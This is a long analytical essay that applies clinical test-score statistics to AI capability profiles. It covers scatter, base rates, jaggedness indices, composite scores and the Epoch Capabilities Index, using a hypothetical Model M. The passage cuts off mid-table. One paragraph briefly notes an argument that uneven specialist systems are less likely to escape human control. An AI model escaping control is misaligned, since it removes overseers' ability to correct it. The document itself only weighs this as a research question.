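Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. The gap between a person's highest and lowest scores tends to grow as tests are added, but the standard deviation of their scores does not. A typical person in the Swiss sample had a standard deviation of about 0.76. The highest and lowest of 32 normally distributed scores are usually about 4.1 times their standard deviation apart, so someone with that much scatter would have a gap of about 3.1 standard deviations on Schretlen's battery of 32 scores. It isn't surprising, then, that most of Schretlen's participants exceeded 3. A figure for scatter is hard to interpret without the number of tests and the formula used.

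A person's highest and lowest scores also seem to be part of their ordinary spread. *Within-Person Test Score Distributions* examined 30 measures from each of 327 healthy adults. None had an abnormally lopsided distribution of scores around their own average, and fewer than 5% had unusually heavy tails. So a healthy person's worst score is usually the low end of a fairly regular spread, not a lone dip in an otherwise flat profile. Model M's 91 looks more isolated, but five scores are too few to judge the shape of a distribution.

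### How common a single low or high score is

Psychologists often count the scores that fall below a cut-off instead of measuring the gaps between scores. Binder, Iverson and Brooks (2009) reviewed research on these counts in *To Err Is Human* and found that low scores were common in the norm groups of many test batteries. They urged test publishers to report how common low scores are, so that psychologists would stop mistaking ordinary results for signs of impairment.

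Later work condensed such findings into five principles of multivariate base rates, which are base rates that consider all of a person's scores together. *The Other Side of the Bell Curve* (2020) lists them: low scores are common in healthy people, and how common they are depends on the cut-off, the number of tests, and the test-takers' demographic characteristics and intelligence. The paper examined whether these principles also apply to high scores.

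Iverson and Karr (2021) provide figures for both ends of the scale in *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults*. They gave 730 adults who reported no psychiatric, neurological or developmental condition five tests, the same number that Model M's developer used.

| Cut-off for a low score | Adults with at least one | Cut-off for a high score | Adults with at least one |
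|---|---|---|---|
| 16th percentile or below | 42.9% | 84th percentile or above | 48.6% |
| 5th percentile or below | 18.9% | 95th percentile or above | 23.0% |
| 2nd percentile or below | 8.8% | 98th percentile or above | 10.1% |

More tests produce more low scores. With 20 scores instead of five, 73.0% of the Swiss adults had at least one below the 16th percentile. *Using multivariate base rates to interpret low scores* reports 62.8% for an abbreviated battery of executive-function tests. If 20 tests were unrelated, 1 − 0.84²⁰, or 97%, of people would have at least one score that low. The actual percentage is lower because test scores correlate, so some people do reasonably well on everything while others have several low scores.

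Education and ability matter about as much. Among Iverson and Karr's adults, 57.4% of those with less than 12 years of schooling had a score at or below the 16th percentile, against 36.0% of those with 16 years or more. The difference was larger for ability, which they estimated from vocabulary and reading, with rates of 68.7% in the lowest group and 19.2% in the highest. For able people, middling scores on every test can also be unusual. Only 6.4% of adults with high average ability scored below the 63rd percentile on all five tests, so Iverson and Karr count the absence of good scores as possible evidence of decline.

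Model M's 91 for error recovery is an ordinary score among experts in general but a rare one among experts whose average is as high as Model M's. About 27% of experts score 91 or below on that test, and about 56% score that low on at least one of the five. Model M's five scores average 115, one standard deviation above the experts' mean. Only about 1% of experts with that average have any score as low as 91.

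### Rare gaps and harmful gaps

Base rates show how unusual a profile is, but not how much it matters. Since 73.0% of the healthy Swiss adults had at least one low score among 20, having one is weak evidence of a disorder. Suppose a psychologist gave the same battery to equal numbers of healthy adults and patients with a disorder. Even if every patient had at least one low score, finding one would raise the probability that a person was a patient only from 50% to 58%.

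Scatter is similarly weak evidence. *Relative Subtest Scatter on the WAIS-IV in a Clinical Sample* (Gontkovsky, Kreiner and colleagues, 2021) compared 638 patients, most with neurological, psychiatric or developmental disorders, with the norm group. The patients' subtest scores were somewhat more scattered, but the researchers thought the difference was of little use for interpreting an individual case, and they warned that high scatter alone does not show that anything is wrong.

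Binder and colleagues suggested calling a result uncommon if fewer than 20% of healthy people have it, and unusual if fewer than 10% do. In the Swiss battery, with the 16th percentile as the cut-off for a low score, it takes six low scores out of 20 to be uncommon and eight to be unusual. Someone with only one low score might still have a serious problem, particularly if a brain scan shows damage in a region that the tested skill depends on.

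The same distinction applies to a danger threshold. An ordinary weakness can make a dangerous project fail, and many human experts presumably do fail because of one, while a rare weakness might make no difference if the user can easily make up for it. Model M's profile is unusual by the 10% convention, since only about 3% of experts have a gap that wide anywhere in their profiles, but that doesn't show whether the model is above or below its danger threshold.

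Rarity is more useful as a warning against assuming that a model's abilities go together as they do in people. Experts who score 130 on knowledge average 118 on error recovery, and only about 1% of them score 91 or lower. An assessor used to working with human experts would see how much Model M knows and expect it to recover from its mistakes fairly well. That expectation is usually safe with people, but it would be badly wrong for Model M, which scores 91 on error recovery.

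### An index of jaggedness

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a standard way to measure how uneven an AI model is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, begin by turning the model's score on each task into a z-score, with people as the norm group. They then clip it, so that any value above a limit C counts as C and any value below −C counts as −C:

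clipped z-score = max(−C, min(C, (model's score − human mean) / human SD))

One suggested limit for clipping the z-scores is 3. Clipping stops one very large score from dominating the results and avoids infinite values on tasks that no human can do. The clipped z-scores make up the model's jaggedness profile.

The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of those z-scores across all N tasks:

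J = √(sum of (clipped z-score − mean clipped z-score)² / N)

A model has a J of 0 if it is equally far above or below people on every task. J is therefore much the same as the statistic Tanner-Eggen and colleagues calculated for their Swiss adults.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

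| Benchmark | Human mean | Human SD | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. It is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is better than the older model at both tasks, but its gain is larger on the puzzles, so its profile is smoother.

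Model M's z-scores are 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and −0.6, with a mean of 1.0. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 4.0, so J is √(4.0 / 5), or 0.89.

### Judging the index by clinical standards

A psychologist who saw a J of 0.89 would ask how many people have one that high. About 4% of the experts in Model M's norm group do, and the group's average J is 0.53. But in the Swiss sample, whose battery was longer and covered different skills, about 19% of healthy adults had a value above 0.89. Neither percentage can substitute for the other, and a new set of AI tasks would need its own base rates.

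Morris and colleagues use groups of people as their baseline because no single person is equally good at everything, but averaging removes that unevenness. One person's strengths cancel another's weaknesses, so the group's mean z-score is 0 on every task even though hardly any of its members has a flat profile. Only about 3% of Model M's experts have a J below 0.2. An AI system with a perfectly flat profile would therefore be about as unlike a human expert as Model M is, but in the opposite direction.

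Measurement error also raises J, because random errors make a flat profile look uneven. If Model M's five true scores were identical, its J would still average about 0.33. The worked example for the Gemini models doesn't estimate this error. The AIME has two papers a year with 15 questions each. By Miller's formula, a model that gets 88% of 30 questions right has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, or 0.25 on the z-score of 1.99. An error of this size can't explain the gap of 3 between Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores, but a developer tracking small changes in J from one model to the next could easily mistake noise for a real change.

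The choice of norm group makes a larger difference. Morris and colleagues compare the models' AIME scores with an expert average, taken from students who had to qualify for the exam, but compare the puzzle scores with a general human average. Most adults would do very poorly on the AIME. If the same model results were compared with ordinary adults on both tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would probably reach the clipping limit of 3, and its J would rise from 1.50 to about 2.0. Gemini 3 Pro's J would rise from 0.91 to about 1.3.

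The two tasks were also normed on separate groups, so the correlation between them is unknown and we can't tell from these figures how rare the Gemini profiles would be among people. If the two skills were unrelated, about 3% of people would have a J of 1.50 or more on these tasks. With a correlation of 0.60, fewer than 1 in 1,000 would. For Gemini 3 Pro's J of 0.91, the same two correlations give a range from one person in five to about one in 24.

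Two tasks are very few, and Morris and colleagues chose a pair with contrasting results to show how the method works. They describe the benchmarks as illustrative and leave the measurement of actual models to future research. So it would be unfair to treat 1.50 as their estimate of how jagged Gemini 2.5 Pro is, or to compare it with values from a battery of 20 tests.

For dangerous capabilities, clipping is the most serious difficulty. With a limit of 3, a model that is 3 standard deviations better than the experts at a dangerous skill gets the same score as one that is 8 better. Clipping can also make the index J fall when a model's profile becomes more uneven. If a model's z-scores on two tasks rise from 3 and 0 to 6 and 1, the gap between them grows from 3 to 5, but the clipped scores are now 3 and 1, so J falls from 1.5 to 1.0.

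Morris and colleagues concede that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a meaningful human level, such as the 99th or 99.9th percentile (a z-score of 2.3 or 3.1). A ceiling of 2.3 would leave Gemini 3 Pro almost no room to improve its mathematics score of 2.29. The researchers also mention the median absolute deviation, which measures spread with medians and so gives little weight to outliers. This helps when describing a typical score but not when assessing safety, where a single outlying skill may be the reason for concern. A developer can avoid the problem by reporting the unclipped peak scores beside the index.

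### Watching both the floor and the peaks

Morris and colleagues note that compressing a profile into one number loses information. They want developers to track J along with the general floor of a model's abilities and the peaks above it.

Morris and colleagues argue for watching the floor, meaning a model's weakest abilities, because a complex attack rarely depends on one narrow skill. It takes reasoning, technical ability and knowledge of the field together, so a model whose floor is rising may be getting closer to carrying out the whole plan. They also expect a higher floor to make new peaks more likely. But a developer who tracked only the floor could miss a sudden jump in one dangerous skill. Current safety frameworks mostly look for such jumps, and Morris and colleagues think that tracking the floor as well would give earlier warning.

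Model M shows why J can't replace either measure. Suppose its developer improves error recovery from 91 to 112 and changes nothing else. The model's lowest score rises by 21 points, its highest stays at 130, and no score falls. Yet J drops from 0.89 to 0.47, slightly below the expert average. A regulator who treated high jaggedness as the sign of danger would find this drop reassuring, even though the change may have removed the model's main limitation.

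A very uneven model may sometimes be less dangerous for the same reason. Morris and colleagues suggest that a specialist system that needs people to cover for its weaknesses is arguably less likely to escape human control than a more even one. But they also warn that great skill in a narrow field, with little grasp of context, could lead to misuse and accidents. Both ideas are plausible, and Morris and colleagues call for empirical research on how unevenness relates to actual risk.

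Morris and colleagues add that the tools and interfaces users give a model can change its profile considerably, so the jaggedness of the whole system may matter more than that of the model. They acknowledge that jaggedness may be temporary if sufficiently advanced systems learn to repair their own weaknesses, but they expect it to last.

### Comparing one model with a handful of others

A developer may want to know whether Model M's capabilities are unusually uneven for an AI system, rather than for a human expert, but there may be only a few comparable systems. A psychologist with a rare type of patient has a similar problem. Specialized laboratory tasks don't have norms from 2,000 people, so the psychologist compares the patient with perhaps ten or twenty healthy volunteers.

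An ordinary z-score exaggerates rarity in this situation, because it treats the volunteers' mean and standard deviation as if they were those of the whole population. A small group often underestimates the true spread, which makes the patient look more extreme. Crawford and Howell (1998), in *Comparing an Individual's Test Score Against Norms Derived from Small Samples*, popularized a better method among neuropsychologists. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, describe it as a modified t-test in which one of the two groups has a single member:

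t = (individual's score − group mean) / (s × √((n + 1) / n))

Here n is the size of the comparison group and s is its standard deviation. The square root allows for error in the group mean. The psychologist then looks up the result in a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution and so allows for error in s. The resulting one-sided p-value also estimates the share of the population that would have a more extreme score in the same direction.

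Rittmo and McIntosh illustrate the method with DF, a patient whose brain damage impaired her visual recognition of shapes. To most people, a small object feels heavier than a larger one of the same weight. Researchers expected DF to be less prone to this illusion when she judged size by sight. Comparing her with 28 healthy volunteers gave a t of −1.72. An estimated 4.8% of healthy people would be even less prone to the illusion than DF (95% confidence interval about 1% to 12%).

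Now suppose that Model M's developer has results from five comparable AI models. On average, they score 15 points higher on knowledge than on error recovery, and the standard deviation of this gap is 10 points. Model M's gap is 39. The ordinary z-score would be (39 − 15) / 10 = 2.4, which suggests that only about 0.8% of such models have a larger gap. The Crawford and Howell method gives:

t = (39 − 15) / (10 × √(6 / 5)) = 2.19

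With 4 degrees of freedom, this corresponds to about 4.7% of comparable models, nearly six times as many. The 95% confidence interval runs from practically 0% to nearly 30%, so five models are too few to tell whether Model M's gap is rare or fairly ordinary.

For a model's score to differ significantly from the average of a comparison group at the 5% level in a two-sided test, it must be 5.0 standard deviations away if the group has three models, 3.0 if it has five, 2.4 if it has ten, and 2.1 if it has 30. Adding models lowers this requirement quickly at first and then only slightly, and it never falls below 1.96. As Rittmo and McIntosh explain, a larger group improves the estimate of the population's spread but doesn't reduce the spread itself. The test can therefore miss a real but moderate difference however many models the developer collects.

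The developer also has to decide which models are comparable. The test assumes the models are sampled independently from some population. Five versions from one company may share most of their training data and methods, so their profiles will probably resemble each other more than those of five unrelated systems would. Their small standard deviation would make the profile of an outside model, such as Model M, look rarer than it is. Adding much weaker models would increase the spread, but the gaps in weak models' profiles may be a poor guide to what is ordinary for strong ones.

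Model M's two scores can be compared directly because both are on the experts' scale. If the tests had different units, the developer would first have to standardize each score within the small group, which adds more error. A revised statistical test for comparing standardized scores works fairly well even with a group of five. However, it can produce many false alarms when an individual is extreme on both tests in the same direction, as a new AI model might be if it far outperforms its predecessors at everything. In one simulation that Rittmo and McIntosh cite, the false alarm rate reached 35% for scores 8 standard deviations from the mean.

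Rittmo and McIntosh recommend using several tasks for each ability, repeated on more than one occasion, to make a convincing case that two abilities dissociate. Model M's developer could follow that advice without finding additional models for comparison. Several tests of error recovery would show whether the weakness is general or specific to one test, even if its rarity among AI systems remained uncertain.

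## What an overall score predicts and what the shape of a profile adds

Model M's developer could summarize the five test scores in one number, or describe where the model is strong and weak relative to its own average. Clinical psychologists have long disagreed about both approaches. Some think an overall score means little when the scores behind it are far apart, while others think the pattern of scores predicts almost nothing once a person's overall level is known. Who is right depends on the outcome someone wants to predict, and on how much of each score reflects general ability, a specific skill or error.

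### General, specific and error variance

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general ability he called g. Psychologists now estimate g with factor analysis, a set of methods that use the correlations among tests to work out how much variation the tests share.

Among the experts, 60% of the variance on each of Model M's tests is general, meaning it is shared across the tests. Another 25% is specific to the skill that one test measures, and the remaining 15% is error, as the calculation for difference scores showed.

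Adding the five scores together changes these proportions. An expert with high general ability gets a lift on every test, so the general parts accumulate. Specific strengths and lucky errors on one test tend to offset weaknesses and bad luck on another. If each test has a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the sum is:

general: 5² × 0.60 = 15

specific: 5 × 0.25 = 1.25

error: 5 × 0.15 = 0.75

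The total is 17, of which 15 is general. A difference between two scores, by contrast, has no general part.

| Score | General | Specific | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Composite of all five | 88.2% | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| Difference between two tests | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The composite is thus a good measure of general ability and a poor measure of anything else.

### Why the average is 115 and the composite is 118

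Model M's five scores average 115, but its composite is about 118. A composite measures how unusual a total is, and averaging 115 over five tests is rarer than scoring 115 on one. Most experts who do very well on one test do less well on another, so their averages are closer to 100.

The calculation uses the variance of 17. Model M's z-scores add up to 5.0, and the standard deviation of the experts' sums is √17, or 4.12. The composite is therefore:

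100 + 15 × (5.0 / 4.12) = 118

A score of 115 on one test is higher than about 84% of experts' scores, while an average of 115 across the tests is higher than about 89% of experts' averages. The composite would be 115, the same as the average, if the tests correlated perfectly, and 134 if they did not correlate at all.

The same effect pushes low composites lower. Five scores of 75 on these tests would give a composite of 70, which on an ordinary intelligence test is close to the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. A psychologist who averaged the five scores would put the person five points too high. Similarly, if a developer set a danger threshold of 117, Model M's composite would be above it but its average would be below it, so a threshold for an overall score has to specify how to calculate that score.

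### Does wide scatter invalidate the overall score?

The average of 130 and 91 describes neither skill. Many clinicians therefore learned not to interpret a full-scale score when its parts differ too much. In *Essentials of WISC-IV Assessment* (2004), Flanagan and Kaufman told psychologists to set aside the full-scale score if a child's highest and lowest index scores were at least 1.5 standard deviations, or 23 points, apart. The DSM-5 (2013), the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, similarly warns that very different subtest scores may make an overall IQ score invalid.

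Model M's 39-point gap is well beyond that limit, but so are the widest gaps of about 42% of the experts. The rule would leave all of those experts without an overall score.

Researchers tested the rule by checking whether the full-scale score predicts less well when the profile is uneven. Watkins, Glutting and Lei (2007) compared children with and without significant differences among their Wechsler factor scores. The full-scale score predicted reading and mathematics about equally well in both groups. Kotz, Watkins and McDermott (2008) reached the same conclusion with a different battery, the Differential Ability Scales, even when the gaps were rare as well as statistically significant. Freberg and colleagues (2008) studied children whom schools had assessed twice for special education, about three years apart. The earlier full-scale score predicted later achievement, and the amount of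 scatter added almost nothing to the prediction.

This should happen when scores follow a bell curve and all the tests correlate equally, because a person's average is then statistically independent of the scatter around it. For an expert with Model M's five scores, the best estimate of general ability is about 117, with a standard error of about 5 points, the same as for an expert who scored 115 on every test. Real batteries only approximate these conditions, but the achievement studies suggest that the approximation is good enough.

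Fiorello, Hale and colleagues (2007) disagreed in *Interpreting Intelligence Test Results for Children With Disabilities*. They studied children with learning disabilities, attention disorders and brain injuries, and found that all the index scores shared only a small portion of the variance in full-scale scores. Most of the variance belonged to individual indexes or to combinations of only some of them. They concluded that a global score has little meaning for such children and that psychologists should interpret the separate abilities.

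But a group with uneven profiles will show weak correlations among its scores whatever the tests measure. Among experts whose scores are as scattered as Model M's, the correlation between any two tests is 0.32 instead of 0.60, yet each expert's average still measures general ability just as accurately. Daniel (2007) made a similar point with simulated scores in a reply to Fiorello and colleagues.

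Still, the achievement studies test the composite on an outcome that favors it, because school achievement is broad and depends heavily on general ability. A full-scale score can predict a child's average grades well but be a poor predictor of whether the child can follow spoken instructions. Fiorello and colleagues were mainly concerned with planning help for individual children, and a prediction of average grades isn't much use for that.

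### Leaving out the low scores

When working memory or processing speed differs sharply from the other scores, some clinicians replace the full-scale score with the General Ability Index, a composite of only the verbal and reasoning subtests. This makes sense if, for example, a physical disability slows a child's hand on the timed subtests and the psychologist wants to know how well the child reasons.

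For Model M, leaving out error recovery raises the average from 115 to 121 and the composite from 118 to 125. Leaving it out would be defensible if a fault in the test had caused the low score. But if the dangerous task requires error recovery, the new composite overstates what the model can do. In general, the new composite is no more valid than the original, because it measures a different set of abilities and evaluators have to show that those are the ones that matter.

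### The case against reading profiles

In *Just Say No to Subtest Analysis*, McDermott, Fantuzzo and Glutting (1990) argued against interpreting the peaks and dips in a profile. Much of their criticism concerned ipsative scores, which compare each result with the person's own average instead of the norm group's. Clinicians used these scores to identify relative strengths and weaknesses.

Ipsative scores, which subtract each expert's own average from their test scores, discard the most dependable part of a test result. On Model M's tests, 85% of the variance in a score is reliable. Subtracting the average removes the general part of the score, leaving less than a quarter of that reliable variance and most of the error.

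These deviations are also easy to misread because they must add up to zero. Model M's knowledge score is 15 points above its own average. If the developer improved error recovery from 91 to 112, the average would rise to 119.2, and knowledge would be only 10.8 points above it. Planning, now 3 points below average, would be 7.2 below. An assessor comparing the two versions might report that planning had become a weakness, even though the planning score had not changed.

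The critics also point to studies of school achievement, which have generally found that adding the index scores to the full-scale score improves prediction only slightly.

De Jong (2023), in *The Validity of WISC-V Profiles of Strengths and Weaknesses*, tested profile reading more directly, with a simulation of the Dutch edition of the Wechsler children's scale. The test's designers assume that five broad abilities, such as working memory, lie between general ability and the single subtests, and that an index score built from two subtests measures each broad ability. De Jong divided each score into four parts: general ability, broad ability, what is specific to one subtest, and error. Excluding the processing-speed subtests, general ability accounted for an average of 40% of the variance in a subtest and broad ability for only 15%. Across all the subtests, about 31% of the variance was specific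 to a single subtest.

He then simulated a million children from this model, so he knew their true broad abilities. For each child, he subtracted the overall score from each index score and used the publisher's cut-offs at the 5% significance level to identify relative weaknesses.

| Index | General ability's share of the index score | Broad ability's share of the index score | Broad ability's share of the difference from the overall score | Apparent weaknesses with a true weakness in the broad ability |
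|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 44% | 33% | 48% | 67% |
| Visual spatial | 58% | 17% | 30% | 55% |
| Fluid reasoning | 58% | 5% | 9% | 43% |
| Working memory | 45% | 21% | 30% | 59% |
| Processing speed | 25% | 45% | 49% | 73% |

Subtracting the overall score increases the share that comes from the broad ability, but never to the 50% that de Jong takes as a minimum for clinical use. A psychologist who told parents that their child had a weakness in fluid reasoning would be wrong more than half the time.

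The apparent weaknesses are useful as hints but too unreliable for deciding what help a child needs. De Jong counted a broad ability as weak if it was roughly 0.7 standard deviations below average, which is true of about a quarter of all children. An apparent weakness raised that probability to between 43% and 73%. De Jong gives a comparison figure of about 30% for children with no apparent weakness, but this seems to omit children with no underlying weakness, since it is higher than the rate among all children.

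According to de Jong, Watkins and Canivez (2022) conclude that even the index scores are of questionable value for clinical decisions, because broad ability accounts for only a small share of them. De Jong doubts that this follows. A vocabulary test is probably the best measure of a child's vocabulary even though its scores depend heavily on general ability, and removing that part would not make it a better measure. He objects to interpreting the differences between scores. Likewise, Model M's score of 91 is better evidence of how its error recovery compares with experts' than the 39-point gap is of a special weakness.

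### The defense of profiles

Alan Kaufman, who helped Wechsler revise the children's scale, taught psychologists to treat a dip in a profile as only a hypothesis. The psychologist looks for support in other subtests that need the same skill, in how the child behaved during testing, and in school records, and drops the hypothesis if the support isn't there. On this view, the critics' statistics don't test what a competent clinician does, because they are based on the scores alone, without the other information the clinician would use.

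Defenders also point out that groups with particular disorders have characteristic average profiles. De Jong accepts this but replies that a group's average profile often doesn't fit many of its members. He also doubts that a psychologist can test even a hypothesis formed in advance if the only evidence is a difference score with so little of the right kind of variance.

Kaufman's approach seems a sound way to decide what to test next. It fails when the psychologist treats the original dip as the evidence, or searches so much other material for support that something is bound to agree. Gathering new scores is a better check, and Model M's developer can calculate how many are needed.

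The developer has only one test of error recovery, so it can't tell how much of the specific 25% reflects error recovery as a skill and how much reflects the peculiarities of that test. Suppose the proportions are the same as on de Jong's typical subtest, where broad ability accounted for about half as much variance as the part peculiar to the subtest. Then about 20% of the variance in the gap between an expert's error-recovery score and general level would reflect the skill itself. Averaging four different tests of error recovery would raise this to about 51%, and averaging twelve would raise it to about 75%, which is de Jong's preferred level. Running the same test four times would help much less, since its peculiarities would remain.

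### When the shape of a profile matters

Suppose an expert with Model M's five scores takes an equally reliable sixth test. How much the profile helps predict the result depends on what that test has in common with the error-recovery test.

| Sixth test | Prediction from the composite alone | Prediction from all five scores |
|---|---|---|
| A new skill in the same field | 113 | 113 |
| A different kind of test of error recovery | 114 | 109 |
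| An equivalent version of the original error-recovery test | 114 | 99 |

For the new skill, the shape of the profile adds nothing to the prediction, so two experts with the same average get the same one. For the equivalent version, ignoring the profile makes the prediction 15 points too high, enough to put this expert on the wrong side of a cut-off at 100. The middle row is again based on de Jong's proportions, and there the profile makes a modest difference.

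Studies of school achievement mostly resemble the top row, which is why their results usually favor the critics of profiles. A danger threshold can resemble any of the three rows. If the dangerous task draws a little on every ability, the composite is the best guide. If the task fails whenever the person or system cannot recover from errors, the separate score for error recovery matters most, and the developer needs to know how closely the test of that ability resembles the task.

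These predictions apply to human experts. The developer cannot assume that general and specific parts have the same proportions among AI models.

### How scores divide across AI models

Researchers have applied factor analysis to AI models by treating each model as a test-taker. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) cautions that this analogy is mathematical rather than cognitive. A general factor among models therefore need not reflect anything like human general ability.

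Most of these studies find a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the largest component explained 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier figure of 66% from a sample of 591 models. All the correlations it reports between benchmarks are positive, though the correlation between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge is only 0.04.

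Not every factor analysis of language models finds a single dimension. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews the earliest one, which separated comprehension, language modeling and reasoning into three correlated factors. Comprehension also rose with model size.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports a lower figure for a more varied set of benchmarks, with the largest component capturing about half of the variance. A second component was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title.

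The figures of 50%, 75% and 90% conflict less than they seem to, because the general share, like reliability, depends on which models a researcher includes. If a group of test-takers varied twice as much as the experts in general ability but just as much in specific skills and errors, the general share of each score on Model M's tests would rise from 60% to 86%. If the group varied half as much as the experts in general ability, the share would fall to 27%. A sample that runs from small, old models to the newest ones will show a dominant general factor even if the leading models, which are the ones a danger threshold concerns, differ mainly in their specialties.

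Some analyses try to measure how much a benchmark contributes beyond general capability. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a bifactor model, in which a general factor affects every question and a separate factor affects only the questions in one benchmark. The paper notes that the method assumes the factors are unrelated, which is unlikely to be true of human abilities.

Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for a general factor in AI, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but customers want all of them and developers work to raise each one.

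In a deep world, a developer could estimate a dangerous skill fairly well from general capability without testing it. In a contingent world, the correlation would last only as long as developers kept investing in all capabilities at once, and a developer could raise a dangerous skill through narrow training with little effect on the overall score. Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent world and developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence, though neither is decisive.

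### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known general score for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is based on a method developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) to compare models that have not taken the same tests. This is difficult because benchmarks go out of date quickly. The best models all get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, and weak models all get nearly everything wrong on a new one, so the scores can't separate the models within either group.

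The method is a form of item response theory, which testing companies use to compare students who took different versions of an exam. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, along with a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists a difficulty of 145.4 for both WeirdML and ARC-AGI in the current version of the index, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

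A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Overlaps in which benchmarks the models took let them link models that shared few benchmarks or none.

The index's developers assume for simplicity that one number can capture a model's capabilities, though they acknowledge that it cannot do so fully. The assumption works fairly well, as the index explained 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors were systematic, with Claude models scoring higher than predicted on a software benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. In clinical testing terms, these differences between actual and predicted scores are the specific part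 of the score together with error.

Ho and colleagues also checked the index against an outside measure, much as psychologists check full-scale scores against school achievement. They used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long those tasks take a human. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. One mathematics benchmark reached 97%, but on only about ten models. So the index predicts a broad outcome better than most of its component benchmarks do, just as a child's full-scale score predicts one better than most of its parts do.

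Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test because it is meant to measure a broad capability rather than particular skills. Unlike an IQ test, the index has no norm group. Epoch fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 160 therefore can't show whether a model outperforms a novice or a world-leading specialist, the comparisons developers use to define their danger thresholds. The scale also rates tasks by how difficult they are for AI models, and a task it rates as difficult may be easy for people.

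### Indices for single domains

Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The method, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from one domain's benchmarks. The resulting score is like a clinical index score and is on the same scale as the overall score.

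The model with the higher general index can be the weaker one in a particular domain, so relying on the general index can lead someone to choose the wrong model for a task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a general index of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

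In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude's advantage in software held across most generations, while its deficit in mathematics may have been shrinking. A gap that persists from one model to the next is better evidence of a real specialty than a single model's peak, because measurement error alone would be unlikely to repeat it. The gap is still fairly small. When a model's ability is close to a benchmark's difficulty, a gap of 4 index points amounts to about 8 percentage points on WeirdML and 20 on ARC-AGI.

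For a cybersecurity threshold, the domain index is more relevant than the general one because it includes security benchmarks that the general index omits. Epoch AI can therefore give a model a cyber index even when the model has too few results for a general index. But no one has shown how well the cyber index predicts real attacks, and like any composite, it can hide a missing skill.

### Anthropic's index and the argument over pretraining loss

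Anthropic has built a version of the index for its own safety evaluations. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic introduced this version with Claude Mythos Preview and based it on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Using that many benchmarks should make the general score precise, but outsiders can't reproduce it or compare it directly with Epoch's public figures.

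A general index can show that capability is rising faster without showing why. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

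In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use a different general measure, pretraining loss, to slow themselves down. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

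Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

Models with nearly the same loss can therefore differ greatly in capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's index.

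| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
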